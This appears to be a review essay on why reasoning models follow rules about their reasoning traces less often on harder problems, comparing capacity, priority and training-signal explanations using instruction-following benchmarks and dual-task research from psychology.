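# Why constraints on reasoning erode as problem difficulty rises

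## Rules about how to reason, and three explanations for their failure

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Users can give it instructions about both its answer and its reasoning, but it often breaks the ones about its reasoning. In *ReasonIF*, Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025) told DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, to reason in fewer than five words, and asked it for the sum of 10 and 5. The model answered 15, but its reasoning began "Hmm, the user wants me to reason with responses under 5 words", which was already over the limit.

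Such a model writes a reasoning trace between special markers as it works. Everything after the trace is the main response, which is addressed to the user. The model produces both one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, computing each token from all the text so far, including the user's instructions. The trace is therefore ordinary text, which a person or a program can check against a rule.

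A process rule is an instruction about how to do the work, such as "check each assumption before you use it." An instruction like "give the answer as a whole number" is a rule about the answer instead. Process rules are useful in practice because a reader can follow a trace in their own language, a word limit holds down the cost, and a fixed format lets a program inspect the steps. The same wording can apply to either the trace or the main response. Kwon and colleagues applied a rule to the trace by asking the model to format its reasoning accordingly. For the main response, they asked the model to set out its reasoning there, between an extra pair of tags, and applied the rule to that text. A correct answer is no evidence that the model followed a process rule, so someone has to check the trace.

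The compliance rate is the share of outputs that satisfy a given rule. For simple rules, a short program can check each output, returning 1 if it keeps the rule and 0 if it breaks it, and the average of these scores is the compliance rate. Difficulty here means how unlikely a given model is to solve a problem, so the same problem may be hard for one model and easy for another. Kwon and colleagues found lower compliance on harder sets of problems, which is the pattern to be explained. Safety rules matter much more than rules about capital letters or word limits, and they have to hold under operational pressure, meaning deadlines, scarce resources or repeated failure that make a forbidden shortcut attractive.

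### Ideas from machine learning and psychology

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called a reward, and training makes attempts with high rewards more likely. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used outcome rewards to train a precursor model, R1-Zero. The developers also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but otherwise deliberately left the reasoning unconstrained.

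Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier text as it computes the next token. The standard version comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A unit called an attention head, one of many in the model, gives each earlier token $i$ a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Attention weights are never negative and always add up to one, so more weight on one stretch of text leaves less for the rest. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) treats this constraint as a structural limitation of the design. Suppose a rule takes up 15 tokens and a head scores every token equally. If the only other text is 100 tokens of reasoning, the rule receives about 13% of the weight. After 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it receives about 0.15%.

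Researchers broadly agree that working memory consists of the mechanisms and processes that keep available the mental representations a person most needs for the current task (Oberauer, 2019, *Working Memory and Attention*). It holds little at a time. *We Need a Taxonomy of Working Memory*, a commentary on that review, points out that its contents include goals and task rules as well as the material being worked on. Someone doing mental arithmetic under a rule must keep both the numbers and the rule in mind.

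Executive function covers the abilities that keep behaviour directed at a goal. In *Executive Functions*, Diamond (2013) lists three core ones: inhibition, which overrides a habit or an impulse; working memory; and cognitive flexibility, which includes switching between tasks. In the Stroop task, for example, a person sees the word "green" printed in red and must name the ink colour, which requires inhibiting the habit of reading. In *Miyake Revisited*, Demeyer, De Pue and colleagues (2026) use a similar list under the name "cognitive control" and note that researchers still disagree on how separate these abilities are.

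Four more terms come from the same research. Load is the demand that concurrent work places on a person or model while a rule applies. A dual-task cost is the loss of performance on one task caused by doing another at the same time. Prospective memory is remembering to carry out an intention later, while busy with something else. Goal neglect is failing to follow a rule that one understands and can repeat. DeepSeek-R1's trace, which restates the five-word limit in a twelve-word sentence, looks like goal neglect from the outside, though its cause may not resemble the human one.

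### The three accounts

On the capacity account, a hard problem uses up a limited resource that the model also needs for keeping the rule. Oberauer describes the human version as a quantity that a person can divide among several processes, each of which runs better the more it gets. In a language model, the obvious candidate is attention weight. Hard problems tend to produce long traces, and *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) suggests that a long trace puts distance between an instruction and the final answer and may dilute the model's attention to the instruction. *When Thinking Fails* (2025) also offers a shift of attention as a partial explanation of why reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. But the calculation above unrealistically assumes equal scores. A head that scores the rule highly enough can keep the rule's share of attention steady through a long trace,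 and since each head distributes its own attention weight, some heads could stay on the rule while others work on the problem. Lindsay (2020), in *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning*, also warns that this form of attention has less in common with biological attention than earlier artificial versions had. The capacity account therefore needs evidence beyond the shared word "attention" that the rule and the problem compete for a limited resource.

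On the priority account, the model has enough capacity to keep the rule on a hard problem, but solving the problem takes priority. Oberauer draws a parallel distinction for people, between attention as a limited resource and attention as the selection of some information for processing ahead of the rest. In a language model, priority describes which influence prevails when the rule favours one next token and progress on the problem favours another, and it need not imply that the model wants anything. On an easy problem the two seldom conflict, because many ways of writing out the working lead to the right answer. On a hard problem fewer do, so a rule that excludes the most practised way hinders progress more, and compliance drops. The account's distinctive claim is that the model can still keep the rule, so the same model should do so on the same problem if the rule is given more weight.

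The training-signal account, which Kwon and colleagues propose in their conclusion, is that rules about reasoning fail because training rewarded answers but not how the model reasoned. The training of DeepSeek-R1 roughly fits this account. The model earned rewards for correct answers, and when DeepSeek-AI later added a helpfulness score, it applied the score only to the final summary, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. One reward did measure the share of words in the trace that belonged to the target language, and a harmlessness score covered the trace as well as the summary, but neither taught the model to obey whatever rule a user might set for its reasoning. The model may not even have learned that "when reasoning" refers to the text between the markers, since, as Kwon and colleagues observe, people define the trace from outside. Missing rewards explain why compliance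 is low in general, but not why it is lower on hard problems. To explain that, the account needs a further premise, perhaps that hard problems bring out the long, exploratory style that outcome rewards shaped most, while traces on easy problems stay closer to ordinary text.

### Capital letters on a competition problem

One of the rules in ReasonIF requires reasoning "in English and in all capital letters". Suppose a user gives a model this rule with a geometry problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students. The rule is easy to understand and easy to check, since a single lower-case letter breaks it. But it applies to every word, so the model has thousands of chances to break it in a long trace. The trace might start in capitals, slip into lower case after the first approach to the problem fails, and stay there until the model gives the correct answer.

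According to the capacity account, the model slipped when the work was heaviest. It was drawing on a failed approach, some intermediate results and a new plan, and the rule no longer had enough influence to override its usual way of writing. If this account is right, slips should cluster at the demanding steps, and the model's mathematics should get worse if it keeps writing in capitals there.

On the priority account, the model switches to lower case as soon as capitals make the problem harder to solve. Geometry texts, for example, commonly write A, B and C for the corners of a triangle and a, b and c for its sides. In capitals that distinction disappears, and the model has to invent new names or risk confusing a point with a length. If the account is right, slips should appear where capitals obstruct the solution, and a demanding step should stay in capitals when they don't.

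On the training-signal account, the capitals at the start need explaining as much as the later slip out of them. They may carry over from training on main responses, where following instructions earns rewards. Once the model starts searching for a solution, the trace returns to the style that earned rewards in the past. The same thing should happen with any unrewarded rule about how to reason, even one that takes no effort to follow and has no bearing on the mathematics.

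The sum of 10 and 5 fits the training-signal account better than the other two. It takes so little work that no resource should run short, and a model can surely reach 15 in under five words, so following the rule hardly conflicts with getting the answer. But this is one output, which Kwon and colleagues chose as an illustration, and a rule can fail for different reasons on an easy sum and on a competition problem.

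### What each account predicts

All three accounts can explain a single slip into lower case. An experimenter can distinguish them by changing something and measuring compliance again. For each account, the table lists the results we should expect if that account were the whole explanation.

| Change | Capacity account | Priority account | Training-signal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a reminder of the rule partway through the trace | Compliance rises, most of all on hard problems | Little change, unless the reminder makes the rule seem more important | Little change |
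| Add unrelated work | Compliance falls, even when the problem itself is easy | Little change, unless the new work conflicts with the rule | Little change |
| Raise the stakes of the rule | Compliance rises, and answers to hard problems get worse | Compliance rises, and answers suffer only where the rule obstructs the solution | Little change |
| Train on the rule | Some gain, but compliance still falls with difficulty | Gain, if the training makes the rule count for more against the answer | Large gain, on easy and hard problems alike |
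| Move the rule from the trace to the response | Compliance rises, because most of the work is over | Compliance rises, because the answer is already settled | Compliance rises, because training rewarded responses |

Adding an unrelated task is the most informative of these changes, because only the capacity account explains why, for example, remembering a list of words would make a model forget to reason in capitals on a simple sum. An experimenter would still have to rule out the possibility that the model failed only because the extra task made the prompt longer or unlike anything in the model's training data.

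If compliance rises when a user declares the rule essential, that would not rule out limited capacity as the explanation, because a limited resource can be directed to whatever matters most. *Prioritizing Targets and Minimizing Distraction Within Limited Capacity Working Memory* (Allen, 2019) describes how people use effortful control to keep information accessible, particularly when it has greater value or relevance to their goal. The test should therefore also check whether the answers got worse. Training on the rule is also ambiguous, since it might supply a missing habit, make the rule easier to follow, as practice does for people, or give the rule more weight against the answer. The informative measurement is whether compliance after training still falls as problems get harder.

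Applying the rule to the main response instead of the reasoning trace does little to distinguish the three accounts, since all three predict better compliance. The exception is the distance-based version of the capacity account. The response comes after the whole trace, so it is further from the rule than any of the reasoning is, and dilution alone would make compliance worse.

All three accounts could be true of the same model. *We Need a Taxonomy of Working Memory* objects to Oberauer's division because attention has a limited capacity and therefore has to be selective, so the limit and the selection may be two aspects of the same thing. The same argument applies to language models, with training as an added factor. A model that cannot give full weight to everything on a hard problem has to give something less weight, and if training rewarded only its answers, that would probably be the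 process rule. A reminder, higher stakes and new training would then each recover part of the lost compliance, and experiments would have to measure how much.

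## How far compliance falls as problems get harder

The main evidence that process rules fail more often on hard problems comes from ReasonIF, a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring method) in which Kwon and colleagues paired each of 300 questions with one rule. The questions come from five sources: GSM8K (arithmetic word problems for primary school), ARC-Challenge (school science), AMC and AIME (an easier and a harder stage of the same competition), and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). Each source supplied 53 to 73 questions.

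The six rules require the reasoning to be in a named language, stay within a word limit, use JSON (a structured data format), be in capital letters, contain no commas, or end with a fixed disclaimer. A language-identification tool checks the language rule, and simple text matching checks the others. Kwon and colleagues tested six openly released models from 2025, with 14 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers set in training). They left out Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's o-series because those companies did not provide the reasoning traces the test needs.

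On average, models followed the rule in 15.6% of their reasoning traces, compared with 57.3% of their main responses when the same rules applied there. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B followed the rule in 78.7% of its responses but only 25.0% of its traces. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B produced valid JSON in 75% of the responses that required it but in none of the traces that did. Confusion about which text counts as reasoning is probably not the cause, since compliance barely changed when Kwon and colleagues told three of the models which markers enclose the trace.

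Even 15.6% overstates how often the rules had any effect. Of the 52 language items, 14 require English, so a model that always reasoned in English would pass 27% of them while ignoring the rule. Kwon and colleagues set each word limit so that about 20% of the unrestricted traces from GPT-OSS-120B, the model with the shortest traces, would fall under it. A model that ignored every rule could therefore score about 8% overall. No model ever followed the JSON rule or the capitals rule in its trace.

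### The correlation with accuracy

Kwon and colleagues used each model's accuracy on a source to indicate how easy that source was for the model, then correlated accuracy with trace compliance across the five sources. The correlation was positive for all six models and averaged 0.784 on a scale from −1 to 1, which means that each model tended to follow the rules more often on sources where it solved more problems.

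Hard problems also produce longer traces, which might break more rules whatever the problem. Kwon and colleagues therefore calculated a partial correlation, which removes the part of the relationship that length can account for. If $a$ is accuracy, $c$ is compliance and $l$ is length, the standard formula is

$$r_{ac\cdot l} = \frac{r_{ac} - r_{al}\,r_{cl}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{al}^2)(1-r_{cl}^2)}}$$

The subtraction in the numerator takes out whatever accuracy and compliance share because both vary with length.

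| Model | Correlation of accuracy and trace compliance | Same, with length controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.928 | 0.925 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.863 | 0.335 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.768 | 0.790 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.768 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.387 | 0.101 |

All six values stay positive, but length seems to explain most of the relationship for Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 and almost none of it for the two GPT-OSS models.

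These correlations are uncertain because each rests on only five data points. With so few, a correlation must reach about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level, and only two of the six models pass. When length is controlled for, the threshold rises to 0.95, and only GPT-OSS-20B passes. The agreement between models adds some evidence, but less than six independent experiments would, because all six answered the same 300 items. Each data point is also uncertain. With about 60 questions per source and compliance near 16%, chance alone can move a score by 9 percentage points in either direction.

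The sources also differ in more than difficulty. A school science question and a competition problem call for different kinds of writing, and some of the rules, such as the ban on commas, may be easier to keep in one than in the other. Kwon and colleagues assigned the rules at random, which gives each source only about ten items per rule, and models keep some rules far more often than others. DeepSeek-R1 kept the language rule every time, which accounts for 17 points of its overall compliance of at most 25%, so a source that happened to get a few extra language items would look more compliant just because of them. A rule that a model always or never keeps also can't be used to measure the effect of difficulty. Only three of the six rules are usable in this way for DeepSeek-R1, which may be why its correlation is the weakest.

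Responses suffer from difficulty as well. For Qwen3-235B, response compliance was 69.8 points above trace compliance on GSM8K and only 26.2 points above it on AIME. Writing $R$ for response compliance and $T$ for trace compliance,

$$(R_{\text{GSM8K}} - R_{\text{AIME}}) - (T_{\text{GSM8K}} - T_{\text{AIME}}) = 69.8 - 26.2 = 43.6$$

so response compliance fell by 43.6 points more than trace compliance did. Part of the reason is that trace compliance had little room to fall. It cannot have been above 30.2% on GSM8K, because response compliance cannot exceed 100%.

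The training-signal account doesn't easily explain this by itself, because training rewards models for following instructions in their responses, yet compliance falls most steeply there. The token limit may also have contributed. Kwon and colleagues capped each output at 16,384 tokens, which they considered enough for competition problems. But any trace that did reach the cap would leave no response to check and could not end with the required disclaimer. That would happen most often on AIME.

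### Rules about the response: MathIF

MathIF, the benchmark in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, is larger and has finer gradations of difficulty, although its rules refer to the "answer" or "response" and not to the trace. It has 420 items: 90 each from GSM8K, MATH-500 (mostly secondary-school competition problems), Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench, plus 60 from AIME. The 15 rules cover length, wording, format, and how the response begins or ends. Within each source, a third of the items have one rule, a third have two and a third have three, so a difference between sources cannot come from the number of rules.

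The paper scores 23 models on strict compliance, the share of items on which a model followed every rule, and soft compliance, the average share of rules followed. The best model, Qwen3-14B, reached 50.7% strict compliance. The table gives strict compliance by source, averaged over all 23 models and for two models of the same size.

| Source | Average of 23 models | Qwen3-32B | OlympicCoder-32B |
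|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 39.5% | 73.3% | 36.7% |
| MATH-500 | 25.3% | 40.0% | 36.7% |
| Minerva | 31.6% | 52.2% | 37.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 20.2% | 26.7% | 31.1% |
| AIME | 16.7% | 18.3% | 38.3% |

Compliance on AIME is less than half of what it is on GSM8K. Soft compliance also falls, from 58.6% to 35.3%, so the drop is not an artefact of strict scoring. The drop varies widely between models. Qwen3-32B lost 55 points between GSM8K and AIME. OlympicCoder-32B, a model trained for competition programming, lost none, although its compliance on easy problems was high enough to fall substantially. Two Open-Reasoner-Zero models also showed no drop, but they followed so few rules on easy problems (13% to 16%) that their compliance could not have fallen much.

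Minerva also doesn't fit the pattern if difficulty means how unlikely a model is to solve a problem. In the paper's separate tests of mathematical accuracy, which cover only small models, every model solved a smaller share of Minerva than of OlympiadBench. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, for example, solved 23% of the Minerva problems and 40% of the OlympiadBench ones. Minerva is therefore harder for these models and should have lower compliance, but across the 23 models its compliance is 11 points higher. Something else about olympiad problems must be lowering compliance, and the length of the reasoning is an obvious candidate.

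*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* also sorts the outputs of three models into six groups by trace length. Both strict and soft compliance decline from the shortest group to the longest. This analysis cannot separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, because the long traces come disproportionately from the hard problems.

Another experiment kept the problems fixed and made the traces longer. Whenever DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B was about to end its trace on a GSM8K problem, the experimenters added the word "Wait" to make it continue. As the number of these forced continuations rose from two to eight, soft compliance steadily declined. Since the problems were the same easy ones throughout, the added length itself must have lowered compliance somewhat. But the experiment used one very small model, and forcing a model to continue after it has finished may make it repeat itself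 or reconsider a correct answer. A trace that is long because the problem requires it might not have the same effect. The paper also reports that compliance tended to fall when training allowed longer outputs, and that adding rules made most models solve fewer problems.

### More text, more chances to break a rule

Some of the fall could occur even if a model were exactly as careful on hard problems as on easy ones. Suppose a rule applies to every sentence, as a ban on commas does, and the model keeps it in any given sentence with probability $p$. If the sentences are independent, the probability that a text of $n$ sentences keeps the rule throughout is $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$,

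$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$$

A checker that passes or fails whole texts would show compliance falling from 82% to 13%, even though the model broke the rule in one sentence out of a hundred both times. By the same arithmetic, if all the rules in MathIF were of this type, writing about five and a half times as much text on AIME problems would be enough to produce Qwen3-32B's fall from 73.3% to 18.3%.

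The calculation fits some rules much better than others. It suits a ban on commas or a requirement to write in capitals, which a single slip anywhere breaks, better than a required closing phrase, which has to appear only once however long the text is. Slips also tend to cluster, since a model that has drifted into lower case will probably stay there, and clustered slips ruin fewer texts than the same number of scattered ones. The calculation is therefore only a rough estimate of the effect of length. If length alone explains the fall in compliance, then compliance per sentence or per step should stay level as problems get harder.

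*AgentLTL* (2026) measures how often tool-using AI agents follow procedural rules, counting compliance per call. Across five levels of difficulty, compliance usually varied by less than 5 points, even though accuracy fell for most models. Gemma-4-26B went from solving 38.9% of tasks at the easiest level to 25.0% at the hardest. The levels may be too close in difficulty to reveal much, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash dropped only from 62.5% to 56.9% and Qwen3.5-397B solved nearly everything at every level. Still, nearly constant compliance per call is what the length calculation predicts, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that a hard task makes agents less careful at every step.

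Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, tested the role of length more directly. Qwen3 models can run with or without a reasoning trace, using the same weights (parameters learned in training). Senthil Kumar ran five sizes of Qwen3 in both modes on the 541 prompts of IFEval, a standard test of checkable rules on ordinary writing tasks, and scored only the final answer. Overall compliance was only 0.55 to 3.52 points lower with the trace on, but between 10% and 20% of prompts passed in one mode and failed in the other.

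The losses were concentrated in rules that demand an exact form, such as all capitals, no commas or a fixed closing phrase, where reasoning lowered compliance by 8.5 points. Reasoning also made some answers much longer. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 30% of each other, the loss shrank to 1.6 points, and with stricter matching it was 1.8 to 2.3 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from longer answers. The matched sample is somewhat biased, because it drops the cases where reasoning changed the length most, and it keeps only 24% to 58% of the pairs.

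By contrast, compliance with rules that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as a minimum number of words or a given first word for a certain paragraph, rose by 5.3 points with reasoning on, and by 3.6 to 4.7 points at matched length. Senthil Kumar sorted the rules into these groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, which makes the split partly circular for those models, but the same grouping then held in all four models from Tencent's Hunyuan family. If reasoning simply used up a resource needed to follow rules, compliance should have fallen most for the rules with the most to keep track of. It rose instead, presumably because the model could plan in the trace.

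These results also count against the suggestion that a long trace weakens a rule by separating it from the answer. That explanation predicts worse compliance with longer traces, but on exact-form rules compliance was slightly better (a correlation of 0.18). The conflict with MathIF may be due to trace length, since a request for a short essay is unlikely to produce the very long traces that a competition problem does. Senthil Kumar also did not grade the prompts by difficulty, so the study can show how much length matters but not whether difficulty has an additional effect.

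### Making a single task harder

A cleaner test of difficulty keeps the subject and the form of the answer the same and makes only the problem harder. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* with vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Each image contained a spiral line with eight coloured dots on it, and the model had to list the colours in order from one end of the line to the other. The line's length and thickness stayed the same across images, but some spirals had more turns, which brought neighbouring parts of the line closer together. People scored 100% on the loosest spirals and 98.6% on the tightest. GPT-5.4, even with reasoning on, fell from 99.5% to 72.5%.

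Hong and colleagues also found that the models changed their method as the spirals tightened. On loose spirals, the models followed the line from one dot to the next. On tight ones, they often used geometry instead, sorting dots into inner and outer rings, estimating their coordinates, or ordering them by angle and distance from the centre. GPT-5.4's average trace grew almost sevenfold, from 501 tokens to 3,443.

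The experimenters then gave the models an explicit procedure: begin at the starting point, move only to a dot that a continuous line visibly connects to the current one, and never choose a dot because it is close by. The models still shifted to geometry on tight spirals, where GPT-5.4's accuracy was 71.0%, about the same as before. Procedures that the models had written themselves did not prevent the shift either. The subject, instructions and required answer were the same at every level, so the differences between sources that make the ReasonIF and MathIF results hard to interpret cannot explain why the models stopped following the procedure.

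Hong and colleagues based their evidence for the shift on a count of terms such as "inner ring" and "outer loop" in each trace, which they describe as an indirect indicator, and did not measure a compliance rate. Because the count is per trace and not per sentence, a much longer trace will contain more of these terms even if the model's style has not changed. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no rise. The quoted excerpts are more persuasive, since in some of them the model abandons the line completely and ranks the dots by their distance from the centre. But they are selected examples, and for three of the six models they come from summaries because the full traces were not available.

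To follow the line in the spiral experiment, a model has to see where it continues, which becomes harder as the turns get closer together. Hong and colleagues examined the internal states of a smaller open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and found that information about the next dot weakened when other lines ran nearby. The models may have abandoned the procedure because they could no longer carry it out. A rule about writing in capital letters is different, since a hard geometry problem does not make capitals harder to produce. The spiral experiment is therefore good evidence that difficulty can make a model abandon an instructed method when the difficulty affects the method itself. It is much weaker evidence about rules that are independent of the problem, which include most of the rules in ReasonIF and MathIF.

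### Newer models

Kwon and colleagues' paper and *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* both appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a computational linguistics conference, but the models they tested date mostly from 2025. Newer models still break many rules. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested 14 models on conversations in which users add up to three checkable rules at different points, and the final response must satisfy them all. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, kept every rule in 48.4% of conversations, and the average across the 14 models was 25.1%. The test included only conversations in which a strong model had satisfied all the rules at least once in eight attempts, so the rules were not impossible.

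Xu and colleagues varied the number of rules and the length of the conversation instead of the difficulty of the problem. With three rules, most models passed about a third as often as with one. Conversation length, from four to ten user turns, had no detectable effect, and models broke early rules no more often than recent ones. This is further evidence against distance as the main cause, at least over an ordinary chat. Switching reasoning on raised the pass rate of Qwen3.5 27B from 22.3% to 37.6%, whereas it had slightly lowered the overall scores of the older Qwen3 models on IFEval. The two tests use different rules, so the contrast does not prove that newer models follow rules better when they reason, but it does show that a reasoning trace need not harm compliance with rules about the response.

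*SciIF* (2026) reports a similar effect on science problems. As the number of rules rose from two to five, compliance dropped steeply for nearly all models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, while the correctness of their answers stayed fairly stable. So compliance can fall sharply even when the problem gets no harder. Some of the drop is automatic, because an answer passes only if it follows every rule. A model that follows each rule 90% of the time, independently, will follow both of two rules in 81% of answers and all of five rules in 59%. The earlier calculation for length works the same way, with sentences in place of rules.

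In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied the rule that a model must answer without any visible reasoning, which is a process rule in the strict sense. Models often broke it. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out explicit inference steps in 99.9% of its responses to open-ended questions. Across the six models tested, visible inference was least common on yes-or-no questions, more common on multiple-choice questions and most common on open-ended ones. When Lei and colleagues rewrote the same questions in different formats, supplying candidate answers made it much easier for models to give the answer alone. They conclude that benchmark difficulty cannot fully explain the pattern.

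That conclusion depends on what difficulty means. If an easier question is one that models are more likely to get right, the rewriting changed the difficulty as well as the format, because a model given a list of options can eliminate some and guess among the rest. The rule also interferes with the work, since the model has to reach the answer without writing out its steps. On open-ended questions, a strict instruction raised the share of answer-only responses from almost nothing to about 40%, averaged over five models, and lowered accuracy by about 15 points. At least some of the forbidden text was therefore helping the models answer these questions.

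## What people lose when they do two things at once

The capacity account takes its central idea from psychology, where researchers have long measured the dual-task cost, which is how much speed and accuracy people lose when they do two tasks at once instead of each alone. The experimenter can then make one task harder and see whether performance on the other suffers. Pashler (1994), in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks*, points out that many pairs of very easy tasks interfere drastically in the laboratory, although everyday experience suggests that only demanding or physically awkward combinations cause trouble. Psychologists still disagree about what causes this interference.

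### Reasoning with digits in mind

In the early 1970s psychologists knew that people can hold only a handful of digits in mind, and many assumed that the short-term store holding those digits also served reasoning and learning. There was little evidence for this, and one patient who could hold only two digits showed no general impairment of learning, memory or comprehension. In *Working Memory* (1974), Baddeley and Hitch tested the assumption by filling the store while people reasoned.

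Baddeley and Hitch had participants read a sentence such as "A is not preceded by B", followed by the letters AB, and press a key for true or false (here, true). In one experiment, 12 students solved 32 of these problems under each of four conditions. In two of the conditions, the students repeated a word or a familiar count aloud, which kept their voices busy but gave them little to remember, so the researchers could separate the effect of speaking from the effect of having to remember something.

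| What participants said aloud while reasoning | Mean time per problem | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.79 s | 8.1% |
| "The", over and over | 3.13 s | 10.6% |
| "One, two, three", up to six | 3.22 s | 5.6% |
| Six random digits, new for each problem | 4.27 s | 10.3% |

The random digits made people 53% slower but hardly less accurate. The slowdown was greater on difficult problems, and greatest on passive or negative sentences, which already took longer. Of the human results, this one most resembles the pattern in reasoning models, because the same extra load slowed people more as the problems got harder. The extra load was a memory task, though, while the slowdown appeared in the reasoning.

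Holding one or two letters in memory had no reliable effect on reasoning time. When people listened to a story, remembering three digits barely changed their comprehension score (5.6 out of 8, compared with 5.9 without a load), while remembering six lowered it to 4.8. Baddeley and Hitch concluded that people have a limited work space, which they can divide between storing and processing, and a separate speech-based store that holds a few items while using almost none of the work space. Even six digits, close to the most that many people can hold, left reasoning largely intact, so most of the work space must lie outside the store that holds the digits.

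### The trade-off curve

In 1975 Norman and Bobrow gave the name "resources" to whatever it is that tasks compete for, and distinguished two reasons why performance might stop improving. A task is resource-limited while more resources would improve it, and data-limited once they would not, because the quality of the input sets the ceiling. Navon and Gopher (1977), in *On the Economy of the Human Processing System*, a technical report that preceded their better-known 1979 paper, write performance $P$ as a function of the resources $R$ that a person invests and of the properties $S$ of the task and the person:

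$$P = f(S, R)$$

Imagine someone writing down a message from a crackling telephone line that makes 40% of the words impossible to recover. Suppose the listener has ten units of resources, and each unit yields another 10% of the words until the recoverable ones run out:

$$P = \min(10R,\ 60)$$

The task is resource-limited up to six units and data-limited beyond that. A second task that takes four of the ten units therefore doesn't affect performance on the first, but one that takes six lowers it by 20 points. So we cannot conclude that a task needs no resources just because adding a second task doesn't impair it.

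Now suppose the second task is mental arithmetic, where each unit adds 10 points, up to 100. Dividing the ten units in different ways gives the following scores.

| Units for the message | Message score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 60 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 |

These scores, plotted against each other, form a curve that Navon and Gopher call a performance operating characteristic. It marks the best combinations a person can achieve. A person can score up to 40 in arithmetic without losing any points on the message, but each point above 40 lowers the message score by one. No one can reach a combination beyond the curve, such as 60 on both tasks. Someone who scores 40 on both is inside the curve and could improve at either task without getting worse at the other.

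Real curves are probably bowed outwards, because tasks need different mixtures of resources. Navon and Gopher compare the mind to a farm where picking aubergines works best with five labourers per tractor and harvesting potatoes needs only one labourer per tractor. The farmer starts with five labourers and one tractor on aubergines, and two of each on potatoes. If the farmer moves one labourer and one tractor to the aubergines, the potato crop halves, but the aubergine crop does not double, because six labourers cannot make full use of two tractors. Each further transfer adds less to the aubergine crop.

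Navon and Gopher consider the only valid way to trace such a curve to be changing people's priorities, through instructions or pay, while keeping the tasks the same. Baddeley and Hitch had already measured two points on one. They gave people six letters to remember before each reasoning problem. A group told to treat both tasks as equally important slowed by only 0.19 seconds per problem, but their recall fell from 5.5 letters to 3.7. In another group, a reasoning time counted only if recall was perfect. That group slowed by 2.00 seconds, and their recall fell only from 5.8 letters to 5.0.

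The instructions determined which task suffered, but both groups showed some loss. A limit on mental capacity would predict this, though two data points from different people give only a rough curve. The delay in the group that put memory first was also about the same for easy and hard problems. Baddeley and Hitch suspected that these people rehearsed the letters before they began to reason. If so, they did one task after the other, which need not involve dividing capacity between them.

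### Alternatives to a single pool

Multiple-resource theories assume that tasks draw on several pools of mental resources. If there were only one pool, any two demanding tasks would interfere. Christopher Wickens, the psychologist most associated with these theories, separated resources by the stage of processing, the sense involved, and whether the material is verbal or spatial. On this view, steering a car and following a conversation interfere less than following two conversations. If two tasks share no pool, performance on each can reach its maximum regardless of the other, and the trade-off curve becomes a right angle. The theory explains why interference depends on which tasks are paired, but it is hard to refute if a researcher can propose a new pool whenever two tasks fail to interfere. Navon and Gopher, who favoured several pools, accepted that seeking a single measure of mental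 load might then be hopeless.

Pashler argues that some mental operations cannot be shared between tasks at all. His evidence comes from experiments in which two signals arrive in quick succession and each requires its own response, such as a spoken word for a tone and a key press for a letter. As the gap between the signals shrinks, the second response gets slower, often by almost a millisecond for every millisecond of gap removed. Pashler attributes this delay to a bottleneck, a mechanism for choosing responses that handles only one task at a time.

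Suppose each task takes 350 milliseconds: 100 to perceive the signal, 150 to choose the response and 100 to carry it out. If the second signal arrives 50 milliseconds after the first, the person has perceived it by 150 milliseconds, but the mechanism that chooses responses is busy with the first task until 250. The second response therefore takes 450 milliseconds instead of 350. Making the second signal fainter, so that it takes 50 milliseconds longer to perceive, doesn't delay the response further, because the person would have spent that time waiting anyway. Making the second choice take 50 milliseconds longer delays the response by the full 50.

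Experiments mostly support this. Arbitrary pairings of signals and keys slowed the second response by about 60 milliseconds, however long the gap between the two signals, whereas fainter signals had less effect when the gap was short. When the first response required three key presses instead of one, it took 489 milliseconds longer, but the second response was delayed by only 64, so carrying out a movement does not delay the next task much. Retrieving a fact from memory for the second task, however, does have to wait.

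These results could also occur because people deliberately give all their attention to the first task, as participants in most of these experiments are told to do. Pashler therefore ran an experiment in which the two tasks had equal priority. If people could share attention between the tasks, both responses should have been moderately late. Some participants made the two responses together, but for most, one response came early and the other late, as expected if there is a bottleneck. Pashler acknowledges that a single study cannot rule out sharing.

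Musslick, Cohen and colleagues attribute the limit on doing two tasks at once to the representations the tasks share. *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020) contrasts this explanation with a shortage of central control. In this account, two tasks that need the same representation for different purposes interfere with each other, and control prevents this by letting only one run at a time. In *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020), a neural network receives a stimulus and a code for the task, and the sum of two task codes is the instruction to do both.

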